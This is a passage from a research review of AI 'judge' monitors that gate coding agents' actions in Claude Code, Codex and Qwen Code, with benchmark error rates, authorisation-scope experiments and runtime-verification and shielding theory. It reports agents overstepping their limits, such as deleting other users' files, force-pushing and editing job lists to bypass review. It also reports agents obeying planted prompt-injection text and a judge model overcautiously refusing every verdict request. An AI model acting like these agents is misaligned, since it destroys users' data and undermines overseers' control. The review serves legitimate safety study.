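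Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. The judge now also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the judge the result. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. The harness collects these facts for a fixed purpose, so the judge gets them without reading arbitrary content from web pages or files.

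### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model.

| Test set | Measure | After the fast pass | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

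The second pass removes about 95% of the false positives, and without it auto mode would be very tiresome to use. But the extra reasoning makes the judge more lenient towards harmful actions too, and the second pass releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the fast pass had correctly flagged. About nine of the 52 overeager actions got through both passes (a miss rate of 17%), and the fast pass had caught five or six of those nine.

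Fifty-two actions are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of overeager actions, an approximate 95% interval for the true miss rate would run from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and those may well be harder for a judge to catch too. Anthropic also tuned the fast pass on this same set, so the 6.6% is probably optimistic.

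In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project), and the judge took this as consent to a force-push. In others the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

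The judge lacked a reliable way to determine what a vague request covers. Giving the monitor a longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't have helped, because the judge could already identify these commands as dangerous.

### The reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code

OpenAI's judge for Codex has a narrower role. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the judge reviews a command only if the agent asks to go beyond those limits.

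*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The sandbox protects the machine outside the project folder better than any judge could, because it doesn't depend on a verdict. It protects the work inside the folder much less, because the agent has to be able to write there. The agent could delete a folder of uncommitted notes there without asking permission to leave the sandbox, so the judge would never receive the command.

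The Codex judge, which is a Codex agent, also receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The judge can run read-only checks on the machine to fill in missing context, although OpenAI says it rarely does. It may approve a low-risk action by itself, or a high-risk one if the user has given the level of authorisation OpenAI requires.

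Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, follows Anthropic's design closely. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, a fast pass takes about 300 milliseconds, and if its verdict is to block, a reasoning pass of three to five seconds follows. The judge receives the user's text and the agent's tool calls, with long edits shortened, but no tool outputs. For third-party tools, it normally receives only the tool's name, so it blocks most of those calls unless the user has written a rule for them.

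| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands the judge reviews | Most that do more than read and match no rule | Those that need to leave the sandbox | Those that match no rule |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages | No | Yes, except hidden reasoning | No |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones | No |
| Facts from the machine | The harness supplies a few, such as Git status | The judge can run read-only checks but rarely does | None described |

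In principle, the Codex judge could have found out what Grigorev's state file listed, either from an earlier output or by checking. But the same access exposes it to planted text and the agent's own arguments. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the extra reading does more harm than good, but it used one model and one small test set. Trębacz and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, found that more powerful models are better at recognising both risk and the user's intention. A stronger judge might therefore make good use of material that confused Sonnet 4.6. Whether the extra reading helps is still an open question, because no published test has compared the two designs using the same model and the same commands.

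Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's judge denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This rate can't be compared directly with the 83% implied by Anthropic's test, because Anthropic used real actions, and invented ones tend to be more obvious. OpenAI's judge also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. If the users were right, the judge's false-positive rate on these requests was 0.9%.

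OpenAI reports that its judge detects 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, according to a footnote. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the judge that the missed cases weren't serious, but the lower figure is more relevant to anyone worried about losing data.

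### Newer figures and current defaults

In August 2026, Anthropic published a further study, designed mainly to compare auto mode with human reviewers. The judge blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. These commands were "clearly dangerous", so the 11% miss rate is not especially reassuring.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the judge with synthetic attacks placed in real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the judge more context, including Git status and whether a repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new judge caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is the best evidence so far that extra facts about the machine help a judge, though Anthropic changed several things at once.

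Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the judge had almost no attacks left to block. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The comparison between companies therefore mostly measures the agents' own resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

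The August results do not include a repeat of the March test on real overeager actions, so 17% is still the latest published figure for the problem auto mode was mainly built to solve.

Auto mode has nevertheless become the normal way to run Claude Code. Anthropic released it in March as a research preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, replacing the original default of asking the user. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan and cloud provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data and for unattended runs with no mode set.

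Other vendors have been more cautious. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends that Codex users start with manual approval for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it. Qwen Code's *Approval Mode* describes manual approval as the balanced choice for most development work. Amazon added a judge to its coding agent Kiro in November, and it is off by default (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

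### Is a judge worth its unpredictability?

The best argument for a judge is that a user can set limits in ordinary language. Only the agent received Lemkin's code freeze. In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge also receives a message such as "don't push" and should block matching actions until the user lifts the limit. The agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. However, Claude Code keeps the limit only in the conversation, so the judge loses it if the harness condenses a long history and drops the message. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

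Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to finish tasks pushes it to treat approval requests as obstacles. A separate model that only decides whether an action should run doesn't face that pressure in the same way, but its errors aren't necessarily independent of the agent's. CARE's model released many harmful commands that the same model had written.

The main objection is that nobody can predict a judge's verdict with certainty. It may allow a command today that it blocked yesterday. Anthropic's results suggest this, because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, which is not a whole number, so the figure is probably an average over several runs that disagreed. The model behind the judge also changes. At launch it was Sonnet 4.6, whatever model the user had chosen for the session, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The default is now Sonnet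 5, and users can select another model, so the March error rates come from a judge that most users no longer have.

The vendors largely concede this point. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Qwen Code calls its judge "best-effort" and tells users to put commands that should never run in a deny rule. Claude Code and Qwen Code both apply deny rules before the judge, so users can have both deny rules and a judge.

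Delay is a smaller problem. Qwen Code's fast pass takes 300 milliseconds, roughly 900 times as long as CARE's rules, but that is short compared with the time an agent spends composing a command. In Kiro, the median review takes less than a second. Judges also need a working connection to a model. Their defaults on failure are safer than those for hooks, because Claude Code and Qwen Code both block an action if the judge returns no verdict.

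Judges can also be misled, as OpenAI's own testers found with Auto-review, and OpenAI doesn't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

These weaknesses are tolerable for most commands. If the judge wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way, and if it wrongly allows one whose effects can be undone, someone loses a little time. But a judge with a miss rate anywhere near 17% is too unreliable for irreversible commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

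Some products follow that advice by letting the judge refer decisions to the user. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot allows requests that its judge considers clearly safe and sends all others to the user. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a judge that can allow a call, try a different approach or bring the decision to the user. Of the actions Kiro's judge reviewed in a week of use inside Amazon, it handled about 97% without asking, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%.

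If Claude Code's judge sent every action flagged by the fast pass to a person, it would interrupt about 850 of every 10,000 harmless calls instead of blocking 40, according to a rough estimate from Anthropic's March figures. A perfectly attentive person would cut the miss rate on overeager actions from 17% to 6.6%. Few users would accept that many prompts, but they might accept prompts for the small share of flagged commands that could permanently destroy something.

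## Whether the user authorised the action

Many destructive commands are wrong only because they affect something that belongs to someone else. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete stale experiment artifacts (files left by old test runs) for a range of tickets (numbered entries in a task tracker), when the same storage also holds a colleague's artifacts for tickets in that range. A command that deletes the colleague's files looks just like one that deletes the user's own, and the request doesn't specify whose files may be deleted. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records a case like this, in which the agent proposed deleting another user's artifacts and the model judge approved. When the researchers added an ownership restriction to the request, the judge blocked the same action.

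The restriction changed the authorisation scope, which is the objects and operations that the user's request permits. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its judge identified the danger but got this scope wrong.

### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that tests Claude Code's auto mode on requests with an unclear scope. Its 128 requests cover four kinds of operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stale artifacts. Each task mixes objects the agent may change with similar ones it must leave alone. For example, it may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, which has the same ticket number.

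The requests vary in three ways, shown here for job cancellation.

| What varies | Levels | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How explicit the instruction is | 4 | "cancel the stale job" | "my stale job … could use attention" |
| Blast radius (how widely the request reaches) | 4 | One named job | "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets |
| Where a mistake would land | 2 | Development queue | Production queue |

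The combinations give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 requests for each kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran each request once in an isolated container, with imitations of the real tools.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went outside the authorised scope. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (19.8%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only to 32.8%, from 29.7% with no permission checks.

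Some unauthorised actions never reached the judge. When the agent couldn't find the program it expected, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or artifacts instead. Edits inside the project folder skip the judge, so all 51 out-of-scope edits went through. Among the 160 actions the judge did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it blocked both kinds at about the same rate.

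The judge seems to have reacted to how alarming a command looked. The overall miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although Ji and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. Moving from development to production lowered the miss rate from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised the false-positive rate from 9.2% to 34.8%.

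The labels may also contain errors. Claude Opus decided whether each action stayed within the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of all 253 labels would be disputed, so reversing only six may understate how much labelling errors affect the miss rate.

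A more basic problem is that the answer key is narrower than the wording of some requests. In the widest requests, the researchers replaced "my stale jobs" with "the stale jobs", but the answer key still counts only the user's own jobs as authorised. A careful assistant might ask whose jobs the user meant, but the wording doesn't rule out other people's jobs. The 81% therefore includes cases that the judge could not have decided correctly from the request, and it doesn't contradict the 17% that Anthropic measured on actions from ordinary work.

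### Three judges that could not tell the difference

Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code in November 2026. They replaced the model's labels with answer keys that a program can check, and counted only actions that reached each product's judge. In their set-up, the Codex judge also reviewed commands that would change something inside the sandbox.

The last column of the table adds the two error rates. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to whether the user authorised the action, it blocks the same share, *p*, of authorised and unauthorised actions. Its false-positive rate is then *p* and its miss rate is 1 − *p*, so they add up to 100% however strict the judge is.

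| Judge | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in April, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% | 102% |
| Claude Code in November | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 91% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 103% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 111% |

All four sums are close to 100%. Codex's judge approved nearly everything and Claude Code's was much stricter, but neither was clearly better at separating authorised actions from unauthorised ones. For the three products in November, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the share of authorised actions and the share of unauthorised actions that each judge blocked.

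Using a stronger model as the judge did not solve the problem. The researchers sent the recorded actions, without running them, to a stronger model from each vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests for a second-pass verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

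More context did not reliably help either. The researchers built a common test from Qwen Code's judge and ran it with nine models on 227 of the recorded actions. Across all models, the miss rate was 58% with the usual input, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with each target's current owner and status added as well. The false-positive rate fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses depended on the model. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

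### Rules that nobody gave the judge

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the three products, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. These rules limited the agent to a certain owner, software component or environment. The researchers knew these rules from the answer key.

A monitor can't enforce a rule about who may delete which files unless it receives that rule. Suppose two users send an agent the same request to delete stale artifacts. One may delete only their own, while the other manages the storage and may delete anyone's. If the agent proposes the same command for both, and it would delete other people's files, the monitor should allow it only for the manager. But the monitor receives identical input in both cases, so even a more intelligent judge couldn't distinguish them. Knowing who owns the files wouldn't be enough, because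 the monitor would still need to know whether the user may delete them.

A judge can still make a good guess about what most users would want. "Never delete another person's files without explicit permission" would be a sensible default, but someone has to write that rule, and it would wrongly stop the storage manager until permission was given.

### Adding one scope statement

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the missing rules to each request. For example, the agent could delete only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to the user `alex` and the component `auth`. The statements described the permitted objects without listing them. The researchers sent the same recorded actions to each product's judge again, with and without the statement.

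| Judge | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-positive rate, original request | False-positive rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the drop in Codex's false positives narrowly missed statistical significance. Tuning a threshold normally reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as CARE's threshold experiments showed. The statement gave the judges information they had lacked, so they could reduce both.

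Codex's judge rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. It rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorised with the original requests, but only six when the scope was stated.

The test also showed that judges can be inconsistent. Claude Code's default judge reviewed the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the original requests, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

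Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar effect with rules that apply to every session, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. Beno tested "decision models", which return a probability for each rule without generating text, on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Some harmless calls, such as moving a file to the bin, closely resembled harmful ones. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to the one-sentence rules, detection improved on all 23 models compared and false positives fell on 21. With the fuller rules, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 98.2% of rule violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product of this kind, and the fuller rules contained distinctions that the labellers had used. Even so, the improvement carried over to 16 scenarios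 written later, where Jev's unnecessary interruptions fell from 15 to 4 out of 60.

### Why a stated rule is not enough

To apply a rule about ownership, the judge must be able to identify the target's owner. A command to cancel a cluster job may contain only the job's identifier, while the owner appears in the output of an earlier query. The judges in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not read that output.

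In the common test, stating the scope lowered the judge's miss rate over all tasks from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs lowered it further to 2%. For job cancellations, stating the scope did not help without tool outputs. The miss rate was 60%, compared with 55% under the original requests, but adding the outputs reduced it to 4%. Tool outputs had not reduced misses under the original requests, so they helped only once the judge had a rule to apply to them.

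These results make a good case for giving judges some facts that Anthropic and Qwen withhold. They don't show that judges should read every tool output, because Yang and colleagues did not test the judges on inputs containing planted instructions. The harness could look up a job's owner itself and pass on only that fact, much as Claude Code already does with Git status.

The judge sometimes approved out-of-scope actions even when it rated the user's authorisation as low. In the second Codex run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Those are poor reasons to override an explicit limit, particularly if the judge has not checked that a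 copy exists.

A monitor can avoid this kind of override by handling simple prohibitions in ordinary code, which applies them regardless of other considerations. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle authorisation, supports this approach for any denial that a program can check. Developers can write such rules in formal policy languages.

### How the statement changed the agents

Stating the scope improved the agents as well as the judges. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in the three products with the scope stated, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in these 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code's agent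 kept trying to write to a memory file, which the product denied, and left many tasks unfinished. The reruns can't be used to measure the judges' miss rates, because there were no out-of-scope actions to catch.

Even without a scope statement, agents rarely made out-of-scope proposals when the request named its target. None of the Claude Code or Codex runs included one, and only 3% of the Qwen Code runs did. When the request covered a range of tickets and left out "my", 31% of runs included an out-of-scope proposal for each of Claude Code and Qwen Code, and 75% did for Codex.

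A larger benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 operations tasks and gave them to five combinations of agent and model, with approval prompts turned off. A program compared the state of the environment before and after each run, so the results do not depend on a model's labels. When the request fully identified the target, 9.6% of the runs in which the agent acted affected a wrong object. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this rose to 75.1%. The agents usually picked a plausible object from those they found and acted on it. They were hardly more cautious on shared or production systems, where they acted in 64.0% of runs, compared with 65.5% elsewhere. The researchers describe naming the exact resource as the precaution that takes users the least effort.

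The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern. The agent was reportedly working on the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, but its instructions did not restrict it to that environment.

### How far these results carry over

AmPermBench's tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and the scope statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users' statements will not always be. A user may forget to mention a shared folder, or may not know that a colleague's files are in it. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken statements, but they cite another 2026 paper, *Intent Contracts*, which clarified only what the environment names meant and still found wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed something. An incomplete statement may therefore help much less than a complete one.

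The benefit may also be smaller on a wider range of tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks with and without text stating what the user consented to. One task was to tidy a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing the consent text raised the share of Claude Code runs with out-of-scope actions from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. When the researchers randomly varied the wording, files and other features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

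So we shouldn't expect one sentence to remove three quarters of a judge's misses in ordinary work. But the argument about missing rules doesn't depend on the size of the effect. When a request is compatible with two different permitted scopes, the monitor needs more information, which the user or their organisation has to supply. In Claude Code, they can put lasting limits in `CLAUDE.md`, which both the agent and the judge read.

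### Deriving the rules from the request

Writing a scope statement for every task would be tedious, so some researchers have a model draft the rules. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has the agent's own model do this before the agent uses any tool. From the user's request, the model lists the web addresses, files and commands that the task should and should not need. The user can correct the list before confirming it. A fixed set of rules, such as a ban on reading stored keys, overrides the list. During the session, the monitor blocks whatever the fixed rules or the list prohibit, allows whatever the list permits, and asks the user about the rest.

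In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to summarise three blog posts and save the summary in `~/reports/`. The drafted rules permit the blog's address, that folder, and the tools for fetching, reading and writing, but not the shell. One post contains planted instructions to steal a private key. The agent follows them and proposes a shell command, which the monitor blocks because the task doesn't need the shell and because the key is off limits. The planted text could not influence the rules, because the model drafted them before the agent opened the post.

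Drafting rules this way defends well against instructions from outsiders, but it cannot supply a limit the user never stated. Given a request to delete stale artifacts for some tickets, a model can work out the storage folder and ticket numbers, but it can only guess whose files to delete. The user's review is therefore the most useful step for authorisation, since a person who reads "may delete everything for these tickets" might notice that the rule also covers a colleague's files. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people notice such omissions, because their security tests all used prompt injection.

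In those tests, ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks stopped across five models from 57% to 87% when the malicious instructions were in skill files (add-on instructions for agents), and from 62% to 90% when they were in tool descriptions. The researchers got these results by refusing every request for approval. Under that policy, the agents kept 87.4% of their normal success on harmless tasks. They kept 95.1% with up to three approvals per task, but the attack results do not apply to that setting because a real user might approve a harmful action.

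The quality of the rules also depends on the model. With no approvals, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its normal success and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more precise rules.

### The cost of asking

If the scope of a request is unclear, the agent can ask the user, but some agents do this far more often than others. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in the open-source agent OpenCode asked in 1.7%. The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but not consistently more often when a mistake would do more damage. A monitor therefore can't rely on the agent to ask before running an irreversible command.

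An agent that asks the user before continuing can still be useful. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, with its permission checks disabled, and in OpenHands, an agent that tends to ask first. Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of Claude Code runs and 1.1% of OpenHands runs, though the OpenHands figure excludes runs that timed out. Across the models compared, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%.

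The main drawback of permission prompts is that they demand the user's attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in the August study, where auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the planted commands, only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers rejected the one they received. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no work of their own at stake, so people may be more careful on real projects.

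Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is less reliable because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may do different kinds of work.

Users pay more attention to some questions than to others. According to Anthropic, they reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, if the agent asked once at the start which objects it may delete, users would probably consider their answer more carefully than they would for the fiftieth prompt about a single command.

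## What runtime verification and shielding can guarantee

The error rates in the previous sections come from tests, and a monitor that does well on a test may still miss the next destructive command. Two older fields of research offer proofs instead. Runtime verification studies programs that check other programs as those programs run. Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A shield keeps the agent from taking disastrous actions while it learns. The proofs are sound, but their assumptions fit robots and games much better than they fit a shell.

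### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These properties require that something bad never happens.

The argument starts from what the monitor lacks. It watches a single run, so the policy has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs. It also can't look ahead, and the program may stop at any moment, so it can't let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put things right. Finally, it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. If P is the set of acceptable runs, the last two points become:

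- If a finite beginning is not in P, no continuation of it is in P.
- If a run is not in P, some finite beginning of it is already not in P.

Together, these conditions mean that every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can repair it. This describes irreversible commands well. For example, "never delete the last copy of a file" is a safety property, but "restore every deleted file eventually" is not, because however long a file has been missing, the agent could still restore it with the next command.

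A requirement to restore every deleted file becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. If the deadline is ten commands, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the deadline passes, although any unrestored files then stay deleted. If the deadline is ten minutes, the requirement is still a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent halts.

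Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, which record what it needs to remember about the run so far. Each step that the program is about to take either moves the automaton to a state or, if the automaton has no transition for that step, leads to a halt. Schneider's first example has two states and forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A similar automaton could address the accident in which Grigorev's agent swapped Terraform's state file and then destroyed everything the old file listed:

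| Current state | Command about to run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List reviewed | Replaces the state file | Allowed, new state "not reviewed" |
| Not reviewed | Shows the user what the file lists | Allowed, new state "list reviewed" |
| List reviewed | `terraform destroy` | Allowed |
| Not reviewed | `terraform destroy` | Blocked |

Unlike a static rule, this automaton can allow or block `terraform destroy` depending on what happened earlier. But it would have helped Grigorev only if it had detected that unpacking an archive replaced the state file. Schneider warns of this difficulty, noting that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the policy writer has to identify them all.

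Coding agents' harnesses can deny a step and let the program continue. According to Schneider, adding this option doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce. The monitor does have to receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. An agent that can edit its own permission settings violates the second condition.

### Monitors that hold back or add commands

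*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress an action without ending the run and can also insert actions of their own. Whether these extra abilities let an edit automaton enforce more policies depends on timing.

Even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must forward each action of an acceptable run before it receives the next one. This is because a monitor that changes an unacceptable beginning also changes every acceptable run that starts the same way.

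If the monitor may hold actions back, it can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check. It withholds all actions until the run so far is acceptable, then releases them together. For example, if a customer has to pay for every apple taken, in either order, the monitor releases the taking and the payment only as a pair. Databases treat transactions in much the same way. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to runs that may never end. For such runs, edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit.

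A shell agent rarely gives the monitor this freedom, because it reads the output of one command before choosing the next. Ligatti and colleagues consider the strict timing right for most programs that wait for a result before continuing. If a monitor holds back a deletion but reports it as done, the agent's next file listing will contradict the report. Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. For local files, running the commands in a copy of the workspace avoids the problem, because the agent receives real output.

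Inserting actions is more practical. *Edit Automata* gives the example of San Francisco's cable cars, where passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts that action, and it is harmless if the passenger shows the ticket again later. A shell monitor could likewise save a snapshot before every deletion. If the agent had already made one, the extra snapshot would only take time and storage. Destructive Command Guard only suggests saving the data, but a monitor that saved it automatically would have less need to assess whether the deletion was wise.

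### Failures that no monitor can block

Data can also disappear without the agent issuing any command that a monitor could block. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs at an action it controls. For example, it can refuse all logins for three time units after a failure, because it controls logins. It can't guarantee that the system answers every request within three time units, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks, which the monitor can only observe.

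"At least one copy of the data always exists" fails this test, even though it is a safety property. If only one copy is left, a disk failure can destroy it, and the monitor cannot prevent this. The monitor could instead enforce the stricter policy "always keep a backup" if only the agent can remove backups. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but may rule out acceptable runs. The designer therefore wants a policy that is only as strict as disk failures require, and shielding is a way to compute one.

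### How to compute a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from two finite automata. The safety automaton encodes the safety property and has an error state for violations. The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment that may leave out details but must include every possible behavior of the real environment that matters for safety.

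The researchers combine the two automata into a game between the environment and the agent. In each round, the environment moves and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches a violation. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can guarantee a win, whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in the same way.

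The standard way to find the winning region is by elimination. Let W₀ contain every state that is not itself a violation. Then repeat this step:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states s in Wᵢ such that, for every environment move e, some action a leads from s to a state in Wᵢ

The first pass removes states from which the environment can force a violation within one round, the second removes those from which it can do so within two, and so on. The model is finite and the set only shrinks, so eventually a pass removes nothing. The remaining set, W, is the greatest fixed point of this step, the largest set of acceptable states that the agent can always stay inside. After each environment move, the shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a state in W.

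In one of the researchers' examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second can flow in, and possibly nothing flows out. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. Opening it at 95 litres wouldn't make the tank overflow immediately, but the agent might then be unable to close the valve in time to prevent an overflow.

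A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The possible shell commands cannot all be listed, and it is hard to say what should replace a forbidden deletion, so a monitor would more naturally reject the command and wait for another proposal.

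Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves as modelled. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. In their experiments, which included a simulated car and an Atari game, the shielded agents never broke the rules and usually learned faster.

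### One database and one backup

A very small model can illustrate the difference between a shield and a simpler check. The model tracks whether the live copy of a database is intact and whether a backup exists. Losing both is the disaster. At the start of each round, the live disk may fail. The agent can then delete either copy, make a backup from the live copy, restore the live copy from the backup, or do nothing. For now, assume that only the agent can destroy the backup.

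| State | In W₀ | In W₁ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies exist | Yes | Yes | After a disk failure, the agent can restore from the backup |
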